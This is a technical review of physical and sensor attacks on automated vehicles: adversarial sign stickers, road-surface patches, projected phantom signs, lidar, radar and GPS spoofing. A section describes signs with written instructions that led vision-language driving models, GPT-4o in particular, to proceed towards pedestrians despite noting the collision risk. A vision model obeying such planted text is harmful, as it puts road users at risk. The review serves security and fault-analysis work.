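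Crude changes to road signs have killed people in ordinary cars. In 1996 a lorry in Florida hit a car at a junction where the stop sign was down, killing the three teenagers in the car. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter over the missing sign, but an appeal court later overturned the convictions. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Another Attack Against Driverless Cars* (2019) recalls an earlier case of signal tampering, the 1963 robbery of the Glasgow to London mail train, in which the robbers covered the green signal and connected a battery to light the red one.

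Pranksters and protesters account for most of the better-known recent cases. In January 2009 someone reprogrammed roadside message signs in Austin, Texas, to warn of zombies ahead. In April 2025 crossing buttons in several Silicon Valley towns began to play imitations of Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's voices. The hackers had replaced the recorded audio, and the lights went on working, so a vehicle watching the lights would have noticed nothing. (Some junctions also broadcast the state of their lights by radio, and forging those messages is a different kind of attack.)

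In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless Cruise and Waymo taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The vehicles did not move until someone removed the cone. Crowds burned a Waymo taxi in San Francisco in February 2024 and several in Los Angeles in June 2025. These incidents caused obstruction and property damage, but none involved a crash caused by a vehicle misreading the road. Researchers developed the optimised patterns and projected signs described below and used them only in tests.

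### How a pattern survives distance, angle and light

A neural network that labels images can give a wrong answer after image changes too small for a person to notice. Such faint changes rarely work on a real sign, because a camera may not pick them up and printers add colour errors. The sign's apparent size, angle and lighting also change as the vehicle approaches, so a pattern computed for one photograph may fail on the next.

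Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, got round this by computing a single pattern for many images at once. They photographed stop signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then made further variants by cropping and brightening the pictures. A computer searched for the pattern δ that made the following sum as small as possible:

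λ‖*M*δ‖ + *N* + average of *J* over all the images

*M* confines the pattern to a chosen part of the sign, so the first term measures how much the sign changes, and λ sets its weight. *N* penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. *J* measures how far the network's output is from the attacker's chosen label after software rotates and scales the pattern to fit a particular image.

The average makes the pattern robust because a detail that helps only from ten metres straight ahead barely lowers it. The search therefore tends to produce shapes that work from most positions. Eykholt and colleagues also confined some patterns to areas that look like graffiti, reasoning that people expect graffiti on signs and ignore it.

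The experiments used two networks built for the study. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. The other used German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and reached 95.7%. In the fixed-position tests, the camera stood 5 to 40 feet from the sign, at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the moving tests, a phone on a car filmed the sign as the car approached at up to 20 mph, and the network labelled every tenth frame. The attack counted as successful only when the network gave the chosen wrong label, which was a speed limit of 45 for the first network and 80 for the second.

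| Change to the stop sign | Network | Success from fixed positions | Success in frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on a poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti lettering | American signs | 66.7% | Not reported |

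A vehicle that acted on a misreading of a stop sign with stickers on it would drive through the junction, whereas a human driver would still recognise the sign and stop.

These figures were obtained under conditions that favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the networks and cropped every image by hand so that the sign always filled the frame in the same way. When they cropped less carefully, the stickers' average success rate in producing the intended label on the American-sign network fell to 70%, although the network still mislabelled the sign 90% of the time. Some of the original successes were also narrow. For example, from 5 feet away and 15 degrees to the side, the network gave the speed limit 39% confidence and the stop sign 30%.

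The two networks only labelled signs that someone had already cropped from the image, whereas a real vehicle's software must first use a detector to find the sign in a full street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection using data supplied by Eykholt and colleagues, who soon reported an improved attack that did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) summarises the dispute and adds that such attacks require someone to modify each sign, and that a person who inspects the sign can see the change. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead.

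### Four production cars

Results from testing a detector on its own may not apply to a complete car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, without naming the models. All were from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

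Researchers reproduced three published attacks that aim to hide a sign, including the detector version of the method by Eykholt and colleagues. The test cars' software is secret, so they computed each pattern against two publicly available detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one in three drives across a rooftop car park in sunshine at 5 mph.

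Two of the 30 (6.67%) worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when a pattern computed for one network was tried on another. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

Most of the published attacks failed on most of the cars, but one commercially available model missed a stop sign every time. An attacker can choose both the car and the place, so the 6.67% average is a poor measure of the risk to owners of that model.

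Wang and colleagues measured whether the car displayed the sign to its driver at the right moment. They tested driver-assistance features, so a missed stop sign meant a missing icon on the dashboard. An ADS that relied on the same software could drive into the junction without stopping.

### What happens when a car remembers a sign

Memory may explain part of the gap between results in papers and results on cars. Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, and dropped it only after passing its position. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an unseen object within three seconds.

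To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work throughout the approach, because one clear sighting is enough for the car to remember it. A fake sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that an attack works on stretch *i* with probability *f*ᵢ. Wang and colleagues calculate the overall chances of success as

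hiding: *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

faking: 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₘ).

If an attack has a 50% chance of working on each of five stretches, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and a fake sign about 97%. Older papers averaged over the frames and would have reported a 50% success rate for both.

Wang and colleagues then applied the formulas to printed patterns outdoors, using networks to which they had full access. The detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average but scored only 6.6% under the hiding formula. The corresponding figures for the strongest of the three attacks were 87.1% and 45.1%. A fake stop sign from the same paper as the strongest attack scored 87.6% under the faking formula.

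The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which they probably aren't. A pattern that fools the software at 20 metres is likely to fool it at 15. If each attack always succeeded or failed on all five stretches together, hiding and faking would both succeed 50% of the time. The true figures for the example therefore lie between 3% and 50% for hiding, and between 50% and 97% for faking. The conclusion that hiding is harder than faking is more certain than the size of the difference.

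Memory also does not explain which cars resisted. The one car without it displayed the stop sign correctly in every attack, while the car that missed the stop sign had a memory that worked. Something else in the cars' software must matter too, but only the manufacturers can inspect it. The low test speed also helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it had far more chances to detect a hidden sign than it would on a normal street.

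For the 50 km/h sign that the software reads as 80, the outcome would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading or overwrites it with later ones, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, but close to the sign, where the image is sharpest, if later readings overwrite it.

### Road markings

Attacking lane markings is a different problem because the vehicle detects them continuously and steers by them. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied automated lane centring, a driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Tencent researchers had shown in 2019 that white stickers on a road without lane lines could make a Tesla follow a lane that did not exist. Sato and colleagues asked whether a car could also be misled on a properly marked road, where manufacturers intend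 people to use the feature.

The attack used a large patch on the road surface with a pattern of grey stains. The patch left the real lane lines visible, and no stain was as bright as the lines. The software still inferred that the lane curved to one side and steered to follow the curve.

Sato and colleagues modelled a car that limits how fast its steering can turn, so at 45 mph a single misread frame moves it sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The error has to build up over many frames, and each small turn changes what the camera sees next. They therefore simulated the car's movement while computing the pattern of stains, so that later stains would still work after earlier ones had shifted the car's position.

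They tested the attack on OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners can fit to more than 80 car models, using 40 ten-second recordings of real driving, half from motorways and half from local roads. They tried to steer the car both left and right in each recording, which gave 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. This required a sideways deviation of 0.735 metres on a motorway and 0.285 metres on a local road. The motorway figure corresponds to a car about 2.1 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane.

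The faintest pattern succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and two stronger ones in all of them. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. Sato and colleagues also compared the patch with two simpler alternatives covering the same area. One was a stain pattern computed for a single frame, and the other was a straight white line. They tried the line in every possible position and kept the best.

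| Length of altered road | Stains computed for the whole approach | Stains computed for one frame | Best straight white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

A single painted line 36 metres long took the car out of its lane in more than half of the scenarios. This result, in the last column, matters for a fault model because somebody could produce such a line through vandalism or careless road marking, without any knowledge of neural networks. Finding the best position took an exhaustive search, so an average line would be less effective.

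A human driver would not mistake the stains for a bend, but few would see a reason to intervene. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the most visible pattern began to affect the steering. For the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same share as for a clean repair patch.

The evidence that the attack can cause a crash comes from three partial tests. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. In a 1:12 paper model of a road, with a printed patch in view of a real OpenPilot camera, the system produced a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. On a real road, a Toyota Camry travelling at about 28 mph hit cardboard boxes beside its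 lane in all 10 runs with the attack and in none of the 10 runs without it.

In the Camry runs, Sato and colleagues fed the false lane reading directly into the software instead of placing a patch on the road, partly to avoid endangering other traffic. The car's other safety features failed to contain the error. Automatic emergency braking never activated, and the collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same faulty lane detection, which makes the false lane a common-cause fault.

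The 2.5-second limit does not apply to a vehicle without a driver, because an attack that needs ten seconds also succeeds if nobody is there to correct the steering. But driverless vehicles commonly have lidar and a detailed lane map, and data from either could conflict with the camera's. Sato and colleagues tested neither, and their results come from one product. Even among older versions of OpenPilot's lane detector, a pattern made for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average.

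Four years later, Curran and colleagues listed altered road surfaces among the proven ways to mislead lane detection. They also criticized the few studies that show attacks on perception causing dangerous driving for not establishing the range of situations in which it could occur. Sato and colleagues went further than most by using a simulator and a real car, but they did not test a full-size patch on a moving vehicle.

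### Projected signs, clothing and other objects

A projector can temporarily display a fake sign on a wall or road. In research reported by Schneier on Security in July 2019, a drone followed a Renault Captur and projected fake road signs for 100 milliseconds at a time. People do not notice images that brief, but the car's driver-assistance system treated them as real signs. The system was Level 0, meaning it only advised the driver, so a false speed limit would have appeared on the dashboard without affecting the accelerator. In a vehicle that automatically responds to signs, the same image could cause speeding or needless braking.

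Ben Nassi and colleagues examined such brief projections, which they called split-second phantom attacks, in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). A car's memory of signs makes these attacks more worrying. If one second of exposure is enough for a car to remember a sign until it has passed the spot, a projector might need to run only briefly. Wang and colleagues did not test exposures shorter than a second, so it is unknown whether 100 milliseconds would be enough for the cars they tested.

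A projection can also mislead a person if it looks real and lasts long enough to see. A projection that lasts a split second misleads only the vehicle and leaves no physical trace, so the vehicle's own recording may be the only evidence that a sign appeared.

Roadside objects and people can also carry patterns. Curran and colleagues cite experiments with objects built to mislead detectors, and with clothing that made the wearer undetectable or caused them to be mislabelled. A vehicle misled by such clothing might fail to brake for a pedestrian whom a human driver would easily see. Objects can also be placed so that a planner stops unnecessarily, in which case the software may have recognised everything correctly but been too cautious.

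### Written instructions to the vehicle

Sign recognisers sort images into a fixed list of signs and cannot interpret other text. Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which can read any text in view and reason about it in words. Developers hope these models will handle rare situations better, but the ability to read a handwritten detour notice also lets them read a notice placed by an attacker.

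In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs bearing written instructions on DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a chain of questions about six camera images and then asks it for a driving action. In a typical scene, the car is waiting at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it, and somebody holds up a sign telling it to go. They also printed signs for a small robot car that faced another robot and should have stayed still. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5.

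The table shows how often each model gave the command the attacker wanted. The DriveLM figures are for images that Burbano and colleagues had not used to design the signs.

| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
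| Robot car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 gave the dangerous answer in a third of the DriveLM tests even with no sign in view (the "without" column), so it would have been unfit to drive anyway. The sign added only 18 percentage points. Nearly all of GPT-4o's errors, by contrast, came from the sign.

For the robot car, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that it was safe. A person reading the same sign would have stayed put, at least with pedestrians in the way. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples, so bystanders might not understand a sign that the vehicle follows.

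A sign's colours can affect whether it works. DriveLM ignored one sign that read "Proceed" but followed another with the same word in different colours. Burbano and colleagues therefore used an automated search to choose both wording and colours, and required each sign to work across many images, much as Eykholt and colleagues had done with stickers. When the only goal was a command to proceed, good wording in plain colours worked on GPT-4o in 66% of cases, poor wording in optimised colours in 58%, and good wording in optimised colours in 84%. The search needed only the ability to query the model and knowledge of its developers' instructions, not access to its internal workings.

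More capable models may be easier to mislead in this way. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) drew instructions onto images in tasks unrelated to driving, and GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, carried out the attacker's task instead of its own 15.8% of the time. They found that the attack depended on a model's ability to recognise characters and follow instructions, both of which developers try to improve. Burbano and colleagues likewise attribute GPT-4o's higher failure rates to its better reading. Neither study tested whether training could teach a model to read a sign without obeying it, and models have changed a great deal since GPT-4o. DriveLM is a research system, and the success rates of attacks on it don't carry over to any vehicle on sale.

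Telling a vehicle to ignore all text except standard signs would stop many of these attacks, but it would also remove much of the reason for using a language model. Road crews write detour notices by hand, and police officers and school crossing guards hold up signs that drivers must obey. The vehicle has to judge who put up the sign and whether that person has authority over traffic. Human drivers mostly judge this from uniforms, vehicles and context, which an attacker can also imitate.

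## False and blocked sensor signals

An attacker can also mislead an automated vehicle without altering the road, by using lasers, radio transmitters or loudspeakers to interfere with the vehicle's measurements of it. Passengers often won't notice, because people cannot see infrared light or radio waves or hear ultrasound.

### How each sensor measures

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors each send out a signal and analyse its reflection. A lidar fires a short laser pulse and measures the time *t* until the echo returns. The distance to the object is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the return journey. A wall 30 metres away returns the pulse after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If someone else's pulse reaches the receiver after 67 nanoseconds, the lidar can record a point at 10 metres, where there is nothing. As *A Secure dToF LiDAR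 SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains, any light that arrives during the measuring window looks like a legitimate echo. A lidar repeats the measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points that software searches for cars and pedestrians.

Automotive radar usually transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. An echo left the antenna earlier, so its frequency is lower than that of the outgoing wave, and the difference gives the distance. If the frequency rises by 20 MHz per microsecond, an echo from an object 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond, about 6.7 MHz below the outgoing wave. A forged wave with a different frequency difference makes an object appear at a different distance. Ultrasonic sensors time echoes as lidar does, but with sound. They reach only a few metres, so they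 are used mostly for parking.

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and a one-microsecond error in a signal's travel time corresponds to about 300 metres. Civilian GPS lacks signal authentication, so a receiver can lock onto a forged signal that is stronger than the real one (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020, *Drift with Devil*).

| Sensor | What it measures | Assumption that a false signal violates |
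|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Travel time of a laser pulse | The light received is a reflection of the lidar's own pulse |
| Radar | Frequency gap between outgoing and returning waves | The returning wave is a reflection of the radar's own wave |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Travel time of a sound pulse | The sound received is the sensor's own echo |
| Satellite receiver | Arrival times of several signals | The signals come from the satellites |
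| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | The light comes from the scene, and the camera is steady |
| Inertial sensor | Acceleration and rotation | Only the vehicle's motion moves the sensor's tiny internal parts |

### Five types of error

Attacks on very different sensors produce a small number of errors, which is convenient for a fault model.

| Error | Example of a cause | What the vehicle may do |
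|---|---|---|
| An object that is not there | A laser adds points in the shape of a car | Brake for no reason |
| A missing object | A laser scatters the points that belong to a pedestrian | Hit the pedestrian |
| A shifted object | A forged radar echo makes a car ahead seem further away | Brake too late |
| A shifted own position | Forged satellite signals move the estimated position sideways | Leave its lane or the road |
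| Loss of the sensor | Strong light or radio noise swamps the receiver | Continue on its other sensors, or stop |

A single technique can produce several of these errors. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports, for example, that replayed lidar pulses can make real objects seem nearer or further away than they are.

Loss of a sensor is generally the easiest error to notice. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes blinding a lidar as straightforward but usually detectable, because the density of points changes abruptly. The effect also ends when the interference stops. A missing pedestrian is harder to notice because the rest of the scene may look normal.

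### Lidar attacks on a single model

According to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), researchers in 2015 sent a lidar's own pulses back to it and produced at least 200 false points. The false object could appear only in the direction of the attacker's device and no closer to the lidar than that device. Later attackers predicted when the lidar would fire next, which removed both limits, though the first of these attacks produced only about 10 points.

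Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried this on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They could place points at all 16 of the lidar's vertical angles and across 8 degrees horizontally, at distances of more than 10 metres. Simply adding points seldom made Apollo's neural network detect an object, so they calculated which arrangement of points it would misread. The attack could place a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle, and *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports a claimed success rate of 75%.

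Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, raised the number of stable false points to 200 and no longer needed to know the network's internal workings. They also described how a false obstacle could hold a vehicle at a traffic light and block the road behind it.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues estimate that a convincing car close ahead needs about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so even 200 points are far too few. The early attacks succeeded because the networks classified much sparser clusters as cars, so a manufacturer might have hoped to stop them with a better network.

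With better optics and electronics, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues produced more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees. They could draw the outline of a car or a person, with errors of about 10 cm within one scan and 35 cm between scans. An attacker with that much control doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the network, because the false car can have as many points as a real one.

All of this work except the 2015 attack used one lidar model, Velodyne's VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues collected nine lidar models to find out how far the results applied to other lidars.

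### What newer lidars changed

Most newer lidars randomly vary the timing of their pulses, mainly to avoid interference from other lidars. An attacker who cannot predict this timing cannot place a false point accurately. A variation of 20 nanoseconds, for example, moves the false point by 3 metres, which is enough to break up the shape of a car. One of the newer models instead gives its pulses a pattern, called a fingerprint, that an attacker cannot predict.

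The table shows how many false points Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could add to the seven models for which they reported this measurement. The success rate is the share of points within the affected angle that they falsified.

| Lidar | Generation | Relevant feature | False points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | First | One laser at a time | 6,523 | 98.5% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | First | Two lasers at a time | 9,711 | 82.9% |
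| Livox Horizon | Newer | Random timing | 19,182 | 79.9% |
| Robosense Helios | Newer | Random timing | 3,203 | 19.4% |
| Intel L515 | Newer | Random timing | 321 | 0.1% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Newer | Random timing | 28 | 43.8% |
| Hesai XT32 | Newer | Fingerprint | 113 | 2.1% |

The 19,182 false points on the Horizon landed at random distances. The VLP-16 was the only one of the seven lidars on which an attacker could choose the shape of a false object. On the VLP-32c, each false pulse affected two measurements at once, so the points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The older experiments with carefully designed false cars are therefore weak evidence about a vehicle with a newer lidar.

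Attackers can also hide real objects from a lidar. One earlier method made a pedestrian's points appear so close to the lidar that it discarded them, as many lidars do with very short readings. It could remove about 4,000 points, but it relied on predicting the lidar's pulses. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues instead flooded the lidar with pulses more frequent than its own, so that one interfered with every measurement in the targeted area. This moved the real points to random distances or into the zone that the lidar ignores. It could remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that newer lidars effectively deterred false objects, but that hiding objects worked on both older and newer ones.

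Random timing makes it harder to fake a car than to hide one from lidar, because a fake car needs points in particular places, while a real car disappears if its points are moved almost anywhere else. With road signs, the memory in production cars makes hiding harder than faking. A single rating for "perception spoofing" would therefore mislead an engineer about both cases.

Recent work still treats flooding as unsolved. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as nearly random noise and cites evidence that existing countermeasures do not prevent missed pedestrians. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* notes that attackers who adapt their pulses can still affect lidars that use timing fingerprints.

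The attacker's main practical difficulty is keeping the laser on target. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes false-point attacks as hard to sustain against moving vehicles because they need precise aim and timing and continuous contact. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a test in which the attacker's vehicle and the target drove at similar speeds, which is easier because the angle between them changes slowly. A stationary attacker beside a fast road would have much less time to carry out the attack.

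Lidar attacks can also shift a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many vehicles locate themselves by comparing each scan with earlier scans or a map, and false points can shift the match sideways. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) vary the false points over time so that the attack works even in cities, where buildings usually provide enough detail for a reliable match. They also found that comparing the lidar estimate with data from the vehicle's inertial sensors exposed the attack.

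### Cameras and radar

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. The camera attacks it covers include using lasers to distort the image of a traffic light, infrared light to create false objects, and strong light to mislead software that estimates distance from images. These attacks depend heavily on the surrounding light and are harder at close range because a nearby object fills more of the image.

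Sound can also blur a camera's image. Some cameras have a stabiliser that uses motion sensors to counteract shaking. Sound at the right frequency makes those sensors register movement that isn't happening, so the stabiliser blurs a steady image. In one experiment in the review, the software failed only when a printed patch and the sound were both present. An inspector who photographed the patch with an ordinary camera might conclude that it was harmless.

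Zhang, Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of software repeatedly giving an object the wrong label. Using recordings of real driving, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" directly in the software. The tracking program started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and, after half a second, deleted the car's track and its history. The new track was too short for the prediction program to use, so for a while the vehicle had no forecast for a car right beside it, even though the car was never missing from the image. A wrong label can therefore be as harmful as a missed object, though the effect depends on how the tracking program handles labels. No attacker interfered with a camera in this test.

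Radar attacks can create false objects, hide real ones, or change their apparent position or direction. An attacker without inside knowledge can do this by observing a radar's transmissions and estimating its wave pattern. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, hiding an object requires a signal strong enough to saturate the radar, which becomes harder with distance. Making an object appear to move gradually requires a continuous series of consistent false echoes.

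Radar errors matter even in vehicles with good cameras, because automatic emergency braking and blind-spot detection often rely on radar. If an attack hides an object from the main perception software and also disables the emergency brake's radar, the vehicle loses a safeguard against hitting that object. Some attacks on radar need no transmitter, since specially made reflective tags can make false objects appear or hide real ones by changing the radar's own echoes.

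### How a satellite signal took over a fused position

Attacking satellite positioning is easier than using the attack to mislead an automated vehicle. The vehicle usually combines satellite positioning with inertial sensors and a lidar program that matches the surroundings to a detailed map. If the satellite position drifts by a metre, the lidar position should correct the combined estimate.

The most common method for combining them is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the vehicle's position and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The filter first predicts the new position from the inertial sensors, then corrects it with each new measurement:

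new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

In one dimension, the weight *K* is *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical size of the error. The filter therefore gives a measurement more weight when the prediction is more uncertain. It also rejects outliers, usually defined as measurements that differ from the prediction by more than 1.96 times √(*P* + *R*).

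The table shows the largest effect one forged position can have without being rejected, assuming the satellite position has a standard deviation of 20 cm.

| State of the filter | Standard deviation of the prediction | *K* | Largest accepted difference | Shift in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 5 cm | 0.06 | 40 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Uncertain | 40 cm | 0.80 | 88 cm | 70 cm |

In the uncertain case, the forged position also reduces the standard deviation of the filter's estimate to 18 cm. The filter then accepts only positions within 53 cm of its estimate. If the lidar program now reports the correct position, again with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the filter rejects it as an outlier because it is 70 cm away. No correct measurement then offsets the next forged position.

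Shen, Won and colleagues found this effect in Apollo's positioning software and called it "take-over". On a local road, the vehicle needed to deviate by about 0.9 metres to leave the road and 2.4 metres to enter the oncoming lane. They first searched each 10-second window of a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, for the sequence of false positions that would move the software's position estimate furthest. In 71% of the windows, even the worst sequence moved the estimate by less than 50 cm. In 14%, it moved the estimate by more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially. On an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 cm.

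Fusion therefore usually worked, and ordinary noise created the exceptions. Take-over was most strongly linked to the filter's uncertainty at the start of the window and the lidar program's uncertainty during it. Rain, fog or an outdated map can make the lidar program less certain, but none of these would count as a fault.

An attacker can wait for a period of uncertainty. Shen, Won and colleagues designed an attack that probes for such a period and then rapidly increases the false deviation. They tested it on six recordings of real driving. When the attack could last two minutes and used the best settings, it forced the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. With settings that an attacker could work out in advance, the average success rates were 84.2% for leaving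 the road and 80.7% for entering the oncoming lane.

If the vehicle's estimated position drifts to the right, the control software steers left to return it to the centre of the lane, so the vehicle moves in the opposite direction to the false deviation. Working obstacle detection may not help, because in the systems that Shen, Won and colleagues considered, only the positioning software checks whether the vehicle is in its lane. Automatic braking also cannot stop an oncoming lorry from hitting the vehicle.

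The success rates come from recorded sensor data rather than from a car that received forged radio signals. The attacker also has to follow the vehicle and track its position closely. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider precision a serious limit, since noise and incomplete knowledge of the receiver often restrict it to about a metre. Shen, Won and colleagues simulated such inaccuracies and found that the success rate changed by less than 4%, which partly answers this objection. The main results concern a single product, so the largest uncertainty is whether other positioning software has the same weakness.

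Shen, Won and colleagues cite an extensive record of real satellite spoofing against ships. One investigation identified 9,883 incidents affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards. These figures show that people forge satellite signals outside laboratories, but not how often they do so against cars. Researchers have also spoofed a Tesla's satellite navigation in a demonstration.

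A Kalman filter is designed for noise with a known statistical pattern, and Bulusu notes that an attacker can shape false readings to match it. A test that looks only for unusual readings will then miss them.

### A false car from laser to brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues represent each attack as a graph whose nodes are the attack, the errors it causes and the physical result. Each link has a condition. In one example, a lidar attack creates a false car ahead and makes the vehicle brake hard.

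A false detection can lead directly to braking only if the false car appears so close that the planner must react at once. A nearby car reflects many points, so it is still difficult to fake one convincingly within about 5 metres on modern lidars.

A longer route can work with a false car further away. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the false car appears 30 metres ahead, seemingly slowing to 5 m/s. The prediction software calculates that the gap will close in three seconds, and the planner brakes for a collision that it expects rather than one that is imminent. The attack has to meet a condition at every stage:

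| Stage | Condition for the attack to continue | How the attack can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | The laser adds points in the shape of a car | Random timing scatters the points, or the laser loses its aim |
| Detection | The network classifies the points as a vehicle | The points are too few or too badly placed |
| Fusion | The lidar reading outweighs the other sensors' readings | The camera shows an empty road |
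| Tracking | The false car appears in several scans and seems to move | Gaps or jumps break the track |
| Prediction | The track is steady enough to extrapolate | The software smooths out the movement or makes no prediction for a slow object |
| Planning | The predicted path conflicts with the vehicle's own | The false car seems to be in another lane |
| Braking | The expected collision is close and the vehicle is moving | The vehicle has room to slow gently |

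Tracking software fills short gaps in detection because real cars disappear briefly behind other traffic. This can help an attacker by turning an intermittent false car into a steady one. Under the rules that Zhang, Luo and colleagues apply, an intermittent error is enough to start a false track, but misleading the prediction software requires a steady error. Dropping tracks sooner would weaken the attack but also lose more real cars.

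Attacks on prediction are less dependable. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and it may not predict the path of a slow object at all. Earlier researchers attacked a neural network that Apollo uses only when the object is close and the road lacks clear lane markings. An attack tested on that network alone could therefore fail on the complete system.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider the longer route feasible with existing lidar attacks. Measurements by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues make this less certain. An attacker could choose the shape of the false points only on the VLP-16, and those points shifted by about 35 cm between scans. At ten scans a second, that shift looks like a speed of 3.5 m/s. Smoothing would remove some of this noise, but it would also blur the slowing that the attacker wants to imitate.

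The graph shows whether a route is possible but does not estimate how often it succeeds. Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every point. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. An engineer can use the graph to find the stages that need testing, but should not multiply guessed probabilities for the stages, because they are not independent.

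### When fusion suppresses a false reading

Whether fusion stops a false reading depends partly on how it settles disagreements between sensors. Suppose the software reports an object whenever either the camera or the lidar detects one. A laser aimed at the lidar then cannot hide a pedestrian whom the camera detects, but the software will report a false car in the lidar data. If the software requires both sensors to agree, it rejects the false car but misses the pedestrian. With radar as a third sensor, a majority vote would handle both cases, provided that the camera and radar can both observe the place in question, which may not be true at night or in fog.

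Real systems often use neural networks that learn how much weight to give each sensor. Against such a system, an attacker has to make the false reading dominate the result. One study in Zhang, Luo and colleagues' review did this by manipulating only the lidar and carefully positioning the false points. Another used a physical object that neither the camera nor the lidar detected properly, making the object a common-cause fault.

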